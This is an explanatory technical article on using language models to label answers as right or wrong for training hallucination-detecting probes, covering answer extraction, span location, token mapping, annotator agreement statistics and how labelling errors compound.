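# Using language models to annotate model outputs: extracting answers, locating spans and verifying labels for training probes

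## What the annotation pipeline does and what a probe needs from it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a language model's internal activations as it processes that text. Researchers who study hallucinations, which are false statements by language models, train probes to predict whether an answer, or a single name or date inside it, is wrong. Training takes thousands of answers already marked as right or wrong. Few research groups can pay people to mark that many, so a language model usually does it.

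An annotation pipeline turns raw answers into labeled ones. The target model writes the answers, and the probe reads its activations. The annotator, which can be a model or a person, assigns the labels. In self-annotation, the same model writes and labels the answers.

### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a vector of numbers that every layer of the network updates. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. In the models used in *Grounding Probes* (2026), a detector of unsupported answers, each hidden state contains between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers. A model with 32 layers produces 16,000 hidden states for a 500-token response.

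A model's hidden state at a given token depends only on the prompt and the text up to that token. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, point out that researchers can reconstruct it later by running the same prompt and response through the model again. So researchers can annotate a response long after the model generates it, as long as nobody changes the prompt or response.

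The usual probe is linear. For token $i$ with hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ it computes

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. With 1 standing for an error and 0 for correct text, training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until $p_i$ comes out high on tokens labelled 1 and low on tokens labelled 0. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers, since taking a reading leaves the network as it was. Readings are also cheap. The probe in *Grounding Probes* needs one multiplication of two vectors, which takes under half a millisecond once the hidden states exist.

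Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a good probe score establishes a correlation between hidden states and a property, but doesn't show whether the model uses that property. A more important limit for annotation is that a probe learns whatever the labels mark. If the annotator tends to mark long answers as wrong, a probe can score well by detecting length.

A linear probe reads one vector at a time, so training one requires deciding which vector each label belongs to. This is easy when the probe needs only one label per response. For example, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reads the hidden state at one chosen position, and *Grounding Probes* averages the hidden states of the whole response.

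The token position still makes a large difference. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes at different positions in the same responses. On trivia questions answered by Mistral-7b-Instruct, a probe on the last token of the response had an AUC (defined below) of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on the exact answer tokens scored 0.85. On mathematics questions the gap was wider, 0.74 against 0.92. Earlier tokens cannot reflect an answer that the model has not yet written, and by the end of a long response the model is writing about other things.

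Long responses also need token-level labels because they can mix correct and invented details. A biography may contain forty correct details and three invented ones, and labeling the whole text incorrect would be wrong for most of its tokens. Researchers can't recover token labels from a coarser score afterwards. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), which trains probes to tag individual tokens, notes that detectors with one score per claim have no mapping onto token-level labels.

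### Three steps on one example

One question that Orgad and colleagues use is "What is the capital of Connecticut?" The target model answers, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", and continues for a few more sentences. The dataset's reference answer is "Hartford".

The pipeline starts with extraction, in which the annotator pulls the answer out of the free-form response and returns the string "Hartford".

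Span location then finds where that string appears. A span is a continuous stretch of text, given by its start and end. Here it covers characters 30 through 37, counting from zero. The probe needs token positions, though, and those depend on how the target model's tokenizer splits the text. If it keeps each of the first five words whole and splits the city into "Hart" and "ford", the span covers the sixth and seventh tokens.

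Verification means checking whether the extracted item is correct, using a reference answer, a search or the annotator's own knowledge. "Hartford" matches the reference, so tokens 6 and 7 get the label 0. If the target model had answered "New Haven", the answer wouldn't have matched and its tokens would have been labeled 1. A simple string comparison can verify an answer like this. When the wording varies too much for that, researchers prompt a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the item.

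A response without a single answer needs the same steps for every checkable item in it. The web-search pipeline of Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, has one prompt that covers both extraction and verification. It is still worth thinking of the steps separately, because each fails in its own way:

- When extraction misses an item, the item may not simply vanish. Obeso and colleagues give every token outside the extracted spans the label 0, so an invented date that the annotator overlooks enters training as correct text.
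- Span location fails when the annotator rewords what it was supposed to copy, a problem that *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports with raw annotations. A span can also be right and still too wide: in "born in 2002", perhaps only the final token, "02", is false.
- A verification error puts the wrong label on the right tokens. Nothing about the resulting record looks unusual.

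### Who does the annotating

"A model annotating its own outputs" can mean three different things, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

The model that annotates a response may be the one that wrote it, another model of similar strength, or a stronger model. Orgad and colleagues tested the first arrangement for extraction by having each of four models extract exact answers from its own responses. In their main experiments, they used one model to extract answers for several models of similar strength. For example, Mistral-7b-Instruct extracted answers from Llama3-8b's responses as well as its own. Obeso and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of 2025, which searched the web to check text written by open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

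A researcher can use a different model for each step. Extracting "Hartford" from a sentence takes reading ability and little knowledge of geography, so the target model may do it well. The target model is less suited to verifying answers without a reference answer. If it wrote a false date because it lacks the correct one, it will still lack the correct one when it grades.

The first reason to annotate with a model is to save money and labor. CH-Wang and colleagues used human annotators for a dataset of more than 15,000 utterances, which required 17 people, a pilot round, revised guidelines and three separate annotations of every example. Obeso and colleagues put model annotation at about $0.70 and 45 seconds per sample. At that price, the 22,000 or so long responses in their training set of some 25,000 samples would cost roughly $15,400. Annotating them one after another would take about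 eleven days, but the requests run in parallel. Price can also determine which model is used. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Claude Opus 5 agreed best with human labels but was too expensive to run on the full dataset, so a cheaper model, Kimi, was the judge instead.

The other reason is that labels go out of date when the target model changes. A new model gives new answers to the same trivia questions, and those answers need new labels. For this reason, Orgad and colleagues define their error-detection dataset relative to the model under analysis. New labels are less necessary for training than for testing. A model produces hidden states for any text it reads, so a probe on it can learn from another model's annotated responses. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on Mistral-Small-24B did so with a difference of at most 0.02 in AUC. Measuring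 how well a probe catches a particular model's errors still requires labels on that model's own text.

### Counting the errors

Researchers test an annotator by comparing its labels with those in a gold set, a small set of items that people have labelled carefully. Suppose a gold set has 200 items, of which 50 are errors. A "positive" is an item that the annotator called an error.

| | Gold set: error | Gold set: correct | Total |
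|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: error | 40 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) | 55 |
| Annotator: correct | 10 (false negatives) | 135 (true negatives) | 145 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the annotator's error labels that are right: 40/55, or 0.73. Recall is the share of real errors that the annotator catches: 40/50, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of correct items that it wrongly calls errors: 15/150, or 0.10. (The false-negative rate is 1 minus recall, here 0.20.)

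Plain agreement is 175/200, or 87.5%. That flatters the annotator, since two labellers who mark most items "correct" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce. By chance both would say "error" on 0.275 × 0.25 of the items and "correct" on 0.725 × 0.75 of them, which makes $p_e$ 0.6125 and kappa 0.68. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

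Kappa depends heavily on how common errors are, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives this as a reason not to compare kappa values across studies. If the annotator above keeps its recall of 0.80 and false-positive rate of 0.10, but only 10 of the 200 items are errors, agreement rises to 89.5% while kappa falls to 0.39 and precision to 0.30. At that precision, most of the items it labels as errors are not errors. Any one of these figures is therefore hard to interpret if a paper doesn't also report the share of errors.

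*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented packages and functions in generated code, reports that its LLM judge reached 94% agreement with 138 human labels, with a kappa of 0.91, recall of 93% and precision of 0.89. These figures are high, but the labelling procedure helped a little. People first labelled the responses without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined every case where they and the judge disagreed. Because they re-examined only the disagreements, this second step could raise agreement but not lower it.

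Probes need one more measure because they score each item, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct items score 0.6 and 0.1, the error scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

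A probe with a high AUC can still perform modestly at any threshold people would want to use. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on Llama-3.3-70B has an AUC of 0.87 on long responses, but it catches only 65% of hallucinated items at a threshold where it wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. Both figures measure performance against the annotator's labels, which are treated as correct.

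### How errors compound

Suppose extraction, span location and verification each succeed on 95% of items. If their failures are independent, all three succeed on 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of items. Out of 10,000 items, at least one step fails on about 1,430.

Errors in the different steps are often correlated. A rambling, hedged answer is hard both to extract from and to grade, and when one model performs several steps, one misreading can spoil all of them. An error in one step can also carry into the next. Obeso and colleagues describe their annotator returning a claim about an investment in Facebook by the firm Accel Partners and marking the sum as wrong, when the response had never mentioned Accel Partners. The annotator had invented the claim during extraction and then graded it during verification. Their pipeline discards any span that does not match the response exactly, so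 the location step catches this extraction error.

Clustered failures do not make the total worse. If all three steps failed on the same items, 95% would survive, and if no two ever failed on the same item, 85% would. The independent figure of 86% is already close to the worst case. (The product is exact, with no assumption of independence, when a researcher measures each step only on the items that passed the steps before it.)

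Clustering changes which items go wrong, which is the larger worry for a probe. Suppose a third of the answers are wrong, and extraction fails on 1% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. Extraction still succeeds on 95% of answers overall, but the pipeline has damaged or lost about one in eight of the wrong answers, which are the examples the probe most needs. Orgad and colleagues kept only the questions with a valid extracted answer, so that failed extraction could not stand in for a wrong answer and teach the probe the wrong signal. Their dataset therefore has fewer awkward responses than the model produces.

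Label errors that are more frequent for some kinds of item than for others are called sample-dependent noise, and they seem to be common in practice. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared automated labels, including those of seven LLM judges, with human labels on 900 question–answer pairs. Many of the methods erred mostly in one direction, and they often mislabelled correct answers that added a true detail missing from the reference.

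## Extracting the answer from a free-form response

Most extraction methods come from benchmark scoring, which only requires identifying the option a model chose, regardless of where or how the response states it. For training a probe, the extracted string must occur in the response, because the next step searches for it there. Extraction should also work the same way on right and wrong answers, since a probe can learn any systematic difference between the two.

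Researchers use four main methods, sometimes in combination:

| Method | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | Almost nothing to run, but someone has to write and tune the patterns | An unexpected format gives no answer or the wrong one |
| Forced answer format | Nothing extra | The target model ignores the format, or reasons less well under it |
| Prompted model | One model call per response | The model rewords the answer, or answers the question itself |
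| Small trained extractor | Thousands of labelled examples, then very little per response | It returns a standardized answer that may not occur in the text |

### Fixed patterns and forced formats

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that matches text of a certain form, such as "the answer is" followed by a single letter. Programs usually try several in order. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five for multiple-choice questions, from explicit markers like "correct answer: B" down to a single letter followed by a full stop at the start of a line. When a response matches the same pattern more than once, *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, takes the last match.

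Pattern matching works well on short, predictable responses. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked 100 outputs per model by hand and found the extraction correct in at least 98% of them, counting a missing value as correct when the model refused to choose. Free text is much harder. In *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a benchmark built from Persian exam questions, the patterns matched nothing in about half of the responses, so GPT-4o-mini inferred the chosen option.

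Different sets of patterns can also give very different scores for the same model. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng et al., 2024) scored Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the patterns from three evaluation programs, and got 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%. If a probe were trained on the third program's labels, nearly all the correct answers in its training data would be labelled "wrong".

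Telling the target model how to present its answer makes extraction easier, but models don't always comply. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, describes a comparison in which every prompt ended by asking for the words "the answer is X". The EuroLLM team checked pattern matching and an LLM judge against 1,200 human annotations and still chose the judge. Format instructions may also lower the quality of responses. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, 2025) describes a trade-off between easier extraction with format instructions and better reasoning in free-form text.

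Forcing a model to answer in a fixed format also changes the responses used to train the probe. If every training response ends in a single letter after "Answer:", the probe learns from hidden states at that letter, but users rarely see such responses. Orgad and colleagues let their models answer freely for this reason.

### Prompting a model to extract

A prompted model can extract answers that fixed patterns would miss. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, reports 98–99% accuracy for its model extractor. An evaluator checked 100 responses and flagged five. A person then reviewed those five and ten of the others, so the figure is reliable only if the evaluator missed few errors among the 85 that no person reviewed. In the one clear error, the response changed an assignment partway through and the extractor kept the old version.

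A more troublesome failure is that the extractor answers the question itself. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o occasionally did so when the original model gave no clear response. This is worse than random error because a capable extractor will tend to supply the right answer, turning a failed response into a correct one. The study's remedy was to show GPT-4o only the response, without the question. But if a response names both a city and its founder, an extractor that can't see the question can't tell which one is the answer.

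Showing the extracting model the question and requiring it to choose an answer is riskier. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gave four models the question, the answer choices and a chain of reasoning, and used a majority vote to decide which answer the reasoning supported. Voting reduces careless mistakes, but all four models may know the right answer and choose it even when the reasoning doesn't support it. The prompt also required exactly one choice, so no model could report that the reasoning reached no answer.

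When a text contains many items, the usual mistake is to leave some out. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compared a model with legal experts on finding the legal issues in court judgments. About 93% of the issues the model extracted were also on the expert's list, but the model found only 60% of one expert's issues and 76% of another's. The experts also disagreed with each other, so some of the shortfall arises because it is unclear what counts as an issue. The study used court judgments rather than model outputs, but an annotator that missed a similar share of the invented details in a model-written biography could leave many of them labelled as correct.

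### xFinder: a small model trained to extract

xFinder is a useful example of a dedicated extractor, although Yu and colleagues built it for benchmark scoring. It takes the question, the response, the answer type and the list of allowed answers, and returns either one allowed answer or the string "[No valid answer]".

The training set had 26,900 responses from ten models on eight tasks. GPT-4 labelled each response twice, using two different prompts. People relabelled every mathematics item and every item where the two labels differed. The researchers then fine-tuned 19 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 4,482 hand-labelled responses to eleven tasks absent from the training data.

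The smallest xFinder model extracted the right answer from 93.42% of these responses, compared with 74.38% for OpenCompass, the best pattern-based program. OpenCompass handles only lettered options and mathematics, so the two averages cover different tasks, but the xFinder model still scores about 94% on those two kinds of task alone. Extracting answers from 800 responses cost $0.02 with the xFinder model and $5.06 with GPT-4.

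GPT-4 scored only 69.57% as an extractor, far below the 98–99% in *LogicSkills*. Models have improved since 2024 and the responses were different, but the labelling rules probably also contribute to the gap. Under xFinder's rules, for example, a response that states two candidate answers without any reasoning has no valid answer. xFinder was trained on thousands of examples labelled under such rules, while GPT-4 had only a prompt.

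Someone training a probe can't use xFinder's output directly, because the answer it returns may not appear in the response. If a response says "the third option", for example, xFinder returns "C", which is correct for scoring. Molfese also warns that model-based extractors make systematic errors, so a high average accuracy may hide kinds of response on which they usually fail.

### Extracting exact answers for a probe

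Orgad and colleagues designed their 2024 procedure with probes in mind:

1. If a task has a small fixed set of possible answers, simple rules find the answer.
2. For open questions, a program searches the response for the reference answer. In the earlier sentence about Connecticut's capital, it finds "Hartford" and stops there.
3. If the reference answer is absent, Mistral-7b-Instruct receives the question and the response, along with a few worked examples. The prompt asks for the short answer, "only the relevant tokens", or "NO ANSWER" if the response doesn't answer the question.
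4. The program checks that the returned string is a substring of the response. If it isn't, the model tries again, up to five times in all.
5. Questions without a valid exact answer leave the dataset. Refusals are excluded too, on the grounds that they are easy to classify as incorrect.

Like the exact-match rule of Obeso and colleagues, the substring check rejects paraphrases and most invented answers. It can't reject a string that occurs in the response for some other reason. Suppose the response is "Many people say Hartford, but the capital is New Haven". An extractor that returns "Hartford" passes the check. (Step 2 would make the same mistake without any model, since it looks for the reference answer wherever it occurs.)

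Orgad and colleagues had each model extract answers from its own responses to 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The success rates were 0.99 for Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, 0.96 for Mistral-7b-Instruct and 0.95 for Llama3-8b-Instruct. These models are small by current standards, so copying out a short answer evidently doesn't require a strong annotator.

"Success" here probably means that the model returned a valid exact answer as defined in step 4, a string that occurs in the response. Such a string can still be the wrong answer. "Connecticut", for example, would pass because it occurs in the sentence about Hartford. The researchers define exact answer tokens as those whose modification changes whether the answer is correct. They mention that this definition is useful for checking extractions by hand, but they give no accuracy figure from such a check. Retries also raise the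 success rate. If the test allowed the usual five attempts and these were independent, a model that produced a valid string on only 45% of attempts would still reach 0.95.

#### A possible confound

On open questions, the order of the steps makes the extraction method almost coincide with the correctness label, a problem that Orgad and colleagues do not discuss. String matching locates the correct answers, because those responses contain the reference answer. Wrong answers mostly don't contain it, so Mistral-7b-Instruct locates them. This is an inference from their procedure, not a measured result.

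That matters if string matching and the model extract different parts of an answer. Suppose the reference answer is "Einstein" and the response contains "Albert Einstein". String matching returns only the surname, but for a wrong answer the model might return the full name "Niels Bohr". A probe that reads the first token of each string would then get surnames for correct answers and first names for wrong ones, and could score well without detecting anything about truth. The last token, which the main results use, is safer in this example because both strings end in a surname. The same problem could still arise if the model tended to include a closing full stop or a trailing phrase such as "in 1921".

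Results on Winobias are some evidence that the confound can't explain everything. Winobias asks which of two professions a pronoun refers to, so simple rules could presumably find both right and wrong answers. The probe still did better on the exact answer than on the last token of the response.

The remedy is to use one extractor for every item and never show it the reference answer. Orgad and colleagues considered using a model for every answer but chose their mixed method for efficiency. At 2026 prices, the saving is rarely worth it. The same concern applies less strongly to any pipeline that tries patterns first and calls a model only when they fail, as *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* does. The extraction method then depends on how the response is phrased, and the model being evaluated may phrase uncertain answers differently.

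A researcher with a mixed dataset can test for the problem by training a simple classifier on each extracted string's length, position and final character. If that classifier predicts the labels well, the probe may be relying on the same properties.

### Responses from reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives extraction patterns many more chances to go wrong. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee et al., 2025) applied five rule-based methods to five such models, counting a response as incorrect whenever a rule found no answer. It also tested its own method, Answer Regeneration. Qwen3-32B's scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, show how much depends on extraction.

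| Extraction method | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrases such as "answer is X" | 15.3% | 3.3% |
| More flexible matching | 47.2% | 33.3% |
| Answer format requested in the prompt | 52.6% | 93.5% |
| A wider range of phrases | 68.4% | 89.6% |
| Last single capital letter | 66.8% | – |
| Answer Regeneration | 77.0% | 95.0% |

The rules failed when models gave an option's text instead of its letter, or wrapped the answer in mathematical markup. When a question asked which statement was *not* correct, a rule that searched for the word "correct" could pick an option that the model had discussed and rejected. On the original MMLU, an easier test, the choice of rule changed which model came first. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the larger Qwen3 models under the exact-phrase rule, but the 14-billion-parameter model led under the rule that accepted a wider range of phrases.

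In Answer Regeneration, the model receives the original prompt and its own earlier output, followed by the word "Answer:", and writes a short final answer without further reasoning. On MMLU this raised scores by between 1.2 and 5.0 percentage points over the best extraction rule for each model. A higher score doesn't prove better extraction, since re-solving the question would also raise it. Jo and colleagues therefore had people read 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed, and the regenerated answer matched the human reading far more often than the rule's answer did. In their check on GSM8K, both methods were usually wrong when they disagreed. Regeneration was right in 16.3% of these cases and the rule in 6.1%.

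Regeneration may sometimes change answers as well as extract them. When models with about a billion parameters regenerated Qwen3-32B's answers, its score barely changed, which suggests that its responses usually contained a clear answer. But R1-Llama-8B, the weakest of the five models, scored 68.8% when it regenerated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did it. Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, may simply have been better at extracting the answers, but it was also given the question and may have corrected some of them. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps because they consider giving the final answer part of what the test measures.

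A regenerated answer is new text, so using it for a probe also requires finding it in the original response. The researchers acknowledge that it sometimes differs from the answer the response explicitly gave, so it is best treated as a candidate that must pass the substring check.

### Intermediate answers in a reasoning trace

A model may propose an answer in its chain of thought, reconsider it, try another and return to the first. Some probes are meant to predict whether each of these intermediate answers is correct, so that the model can stop reasoning once it has one that is probably correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the training data for such a probe as follows.

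"Reasoning Models Know When They're Right" splits each reasoning trace at blank lines and starts a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a phrase like "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash then reads the chunks together with the reference answer and returns each chunk's intermediate answer, if there is one, and whether it is correct. The paper merges chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that has one. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token of each merged chunk, so the pipeline doesn't need the answer's exact position. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset produced 6,259 chunks, 77% of them with a correct answer.

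Extracting the answer and checking it in one prompt uses little compute, but the extractor then has the correct answer in its prompt and could misread an ambiguous or half-finished result in the chunk as matching it. Extracting first and comparing afterwards would remove that risk, and numerical answers can often be compared without a model.

Newer prompts for reading traces include rules that seem intended to prevent known failures. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) divides each trace into ten segments and uses a model to find the earliest one that contains the complete correct answer. Under the prompt's rules, the model must not solve the task itself or combine partial information from separate steps. A statement that crosses a boundary counts for the later segment, where it becomes complete. The segmentation prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) includes a warning that traces often contain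 an answer, further checking and then the same answer again, so the model must not stop at the first statement of the answer. The pieces must also join to reproduce the original trace exactly, which a program can verify.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026), which has several models look for flaws in a trace, rejected using a model to segment the trace because the divisions change from one run to the next and the model may alter the text as it copies. It instead uses a pattern that splits the trace wherever a sentence ends before a blank line.

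When a response gives several answers, researchers also have to choose which one counts. The choice made little difference in at least one probe study. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states from the first 48 tokens, which were meant to come before any stated answer, predict whether the model's eventual answer will be right. Adding hidden states to simple features of the text raised the AUC by 0.243 when the last stated answer set the label, and by 0.254 when the first one did. A potentially more serious problem was that the program that checked for early answers missed those under a bold "Final Answer" heading, and 15 of the responses had already given their answer that way.

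### What to do with failed extractions

Every method leaves some responses with no usable answer. *Promptception* (2025), a study of how prompts affect models that read images, counts them as incorrect. *ABCD* picks a random option if the model gives no answer. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), which evaluates models on medical exams, returns an error whenever a response contains conflicting candidate answers.

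Counting failed extractions as wrong answers is defensible in a benchmark, but it hides how often extraction fails. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, OpenCompass extracted the right answer from 74% of responses but judged 89% correctly, because many of the responses it misread were wrong anyway. Such accidentally correct judgments are less useful for training a probe, because the label may be right while the string it belongs to is missing or wrong. And if every unreadable response is labeled "error", a probe can learn to detect untidy formatting. Substituting a random answer when extraction fails is no better, since the label then has nothing to do with what the model wrote.

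Dropping the failures, as Orgad and colleagues did, avoids these problems but changes the sample. In this invented example, 1,000 answers include 400 wrong ones, of which 100 are hedged or rambling:

| | All answers | Extraction fails | Answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 12 | 588 |
| Wrong, stated plainly | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| Wrong, hedged or rambling | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 92 | 908 |

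The share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 35%, which is tolerable, but hedged errors fall from 25% of all errors to 11%. If the probe catches 90% of plainly stated errors and 50% of hedged ones, its recall is 86% on the remaining answers but would be 80% on everything the model wrote. The bias could run the other way if hedged errors are easier for the probe to catch.

Real failures do seem to cluster like this. Jo and colleagues looked separately at responses that hit the length limit before the model had finished thinking. For Qwen3-32B, these were only 2.8% of all responses, but the best rule found no answer in 31% of them. They were also much harder cases, with only 37% correct, compared with 82% of all responses. Even when an answer was extracted, only 54% were correct. Zhang and colleagues discarded responses longer than 30,000 tokens, which on one set of logic puzzles left 762 training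 examples for their smallest model and 996 for their largest. The missing puzzles were probably among the hardest for the small model.

A researcher can estimate the effect of extraction failures with fairly little work by having a person mark a random sample of the responses where extraction failed as right, wrong or not an answer. If most are wrong answers, sending all the failed cases to a second extractor or a person is worthwhile, at least in the test set. Refusals and unfinished responses need their own category because they contain no answer to probe.

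## Locating the span and mapping it to tokens

Once extraction produces a string such as "Hartford", a program has to find where the string starts and ends in the response, then identify the tokens that cover it. This is easy if the annotator gives the location in a usable form, but language models often fail to do so.

### Quoting, tagging and giving offsets

Suppose a target model writes: "Hartford is the capital. Mark Twain was born in Hartford." The first sentence is right about Connecticut. The second is false, because Twain was born in Missouri. An annotator can report the error in three ways:

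| Method | What the annotator returns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | "Hartford" | The quotation differs from the text, or occurs in it twice |
| Tagging | The whole response again, ending in `@@Hartford##` | The annotator changes other words as it copies |
| Character offsets | Start 48, end 56 | The numbers are wrong |

Character offsets here start at zero, and the end offset is the position just after the last character, so the span's length is 56 − 48 = 8.

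Character offsets are the least reliable of the three. A language model reads tokens, and its input doesn't include the number of characters in each one. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) asked four models for the offsets and text of each translation error. At least 80% of each model's offsets did not match the quoted text, so the researchers searched for the quotation instead.

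A model can correct text while copying it, so that its quotation no longer matches the source. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.3-70B returned "Saint-Gaudens" where the input had "Saint - Gaudens". The paper also cites earlier work in which models corrected typos, capital letters and false statements while copying. Correcting false statements is especially a problem for annotation, because a model that should quote a false date may write the true one instead.

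Tagging shows which occurrence of "Hartford" the annotator marked, but it requires more output tokens. For a 500-token response with ten items of five tokens each, quoting takes about 50 tokens plus formatting, while tagging repeats all 500.

Semin and colleagues compared the methods using four models and four tasks. The scores below are F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for Llama-3.3-70B on two of the tasks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated here over characters instead of items.

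| Method | Names of people, places and organisations | Repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| Offsets | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Offsets, with character positions inserted in the input | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Quoting | 81.7 | 48.5 |
| Quoting, with an occurrence number | 81.6 | 86.5 |

In the artificial repeated-patterns task, the model gets about 100 random words and has to find, for example, every word followed by "dry" unless "house" comes before it. Plain quoting does badly because the same string often occurs several times. Adding an occurrence number, such as "the second 'Hartford'", mostly solves this problem, though the model still has to count to small numbers.

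Tagging was the most consistent method overall. Its lead was clearest on grammatical errors in learners' writing, where a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 31.3 with tags and 15.5 with quotations, presumably because it is hard to quote text full of mistakes without correcting them.

Semin and colleagues also tested LogitMatch, a method that forces the model to quote accurately. When the model begins a quotation, it can choose only tokens that occur in the input. After that, it can only continue with the text that follows in the input or close the quotation. This raised Mistral's score on grammatical errors from 15.5 to 23.0 but lowered Llama's score on names from 81.7 to 79.8. The method requires control over the model's choice of each token, so it works with models that researchers run themselves but not with most commercial ones.

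For probe data, a quotation with an occurrence number seems the best default, because it takes little compute to produce and a program can check it against the response.

### From a quotation to token numbers

Suppose the annotator returns "Hartford" and the label "error". The program then does the following:

1. It searches the response and finds "Hartford" at characters 0–8 and 48–56.
2. It chooses between them. An occurrence number would settle the matter, and so would a longer quotation. "Born in Hartford" occurs only once (ignoring the capital), at 40–56, and the program can look for the city inside it.
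3. It lists the characters that each token covers. Many tokenizer libraries provide this list.
4. It gives the label 1 to every token that overlaps the span. A token covering characters $a$ to $b$ overlaps a span from $s$ to $e$ when $a < e$ and $b > s$.

If the tokenizer splits the city's name in two, the response has 14 tokens. The last four are:

| Token | Text | Characters | Overlap with 48–56 | Label |
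|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | " in" | 44–47 | None | 0 |
| 12 | " Hart" | 47–52 | Partial | 1 |
| 13 | "ford" | 52–56 | Complete | 1 |
| 14 | "." | 56–57 | None | 0 |

A program that took the first match, as Almaghout and colleagues did when they realigned their spans, would choose characters 0–8. It would label the correct "Hartford" an error and leave the false one labelled correct, so this one mistake would mislabel four tokens.

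Token 12 straddles the boundary of the span because many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token. A stricter rule that accepted only tokens completely inside the span would drop token 12. It would also drop the first token of nearly every item in the middle of a sentence, which for a name stored as a single token is the whole name.

The overlap rule can also include too much text at the end of a span. If the annotator quotes "Breakout (2008)" and the tokenizer encodes the closing bracket and the following full stop as one token, the span's last token is only punctuation, which matters for a probe that reads just that token. Trimming punctuation from the ends of a span before mapping it avoids the problem.

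A few other mistakes shift every label in a response:

- Semin and colleagues point out that a model may write "Hello" as "Hel" and "lo" even if its tokenizer would normally store the word as one token. A researcher who tokenizes the saved text again can therefore get different token numbers, and different hidden states, from those at generation. Saving the original tokens prevents this.
- The prompt comes before the response. If it has 20 tokens, tokens 12 and 13 of the response are the 32nd and 33rd that the model reads.
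- Some programs count bytes instead of characters. An "é" usually takes two bytes, so every later offset moves by one.

Joining the selected tokens and comparing the result with the quotation catches most of these shifts. It can't catch a span matched to the wrong occurrence, because the text is "Hartford" in both places.

### What exact matching catches

Obeso and colleagues use an exact-match rule that removes invented spans, such as the Accel Partners claim. They describe these inventions as rare and acknowledge that the rule doesn't make the labels on the remaining spans accurate.

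Some location errors also pass the check. A span may match even though it is too wide or too narrow, or it may match in the wrong place, which is more likely with short quotations. Obeso and colleagues ask for the smallest span that contains each item, which helps the probe but weakens the check. In the Accel Partners case, the annotator objected to a figure of $5 million. If it had returned only "$5 million", and the response had also mentioned that sum in a different context, the span would have matched and the label "error" might have gone to a correct figure.

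Discarding spans can also mislabel tokens, because the tokens of a discarded item get the label 0. This is harmless when the annotator invented the claim, but when the annotator finds a real error and misquotes it, the error enters training as correct text. If annotators tend to correct false statements as they copy them, errors will be discarded more often than correct items, which makes the label noise sample-dependent.

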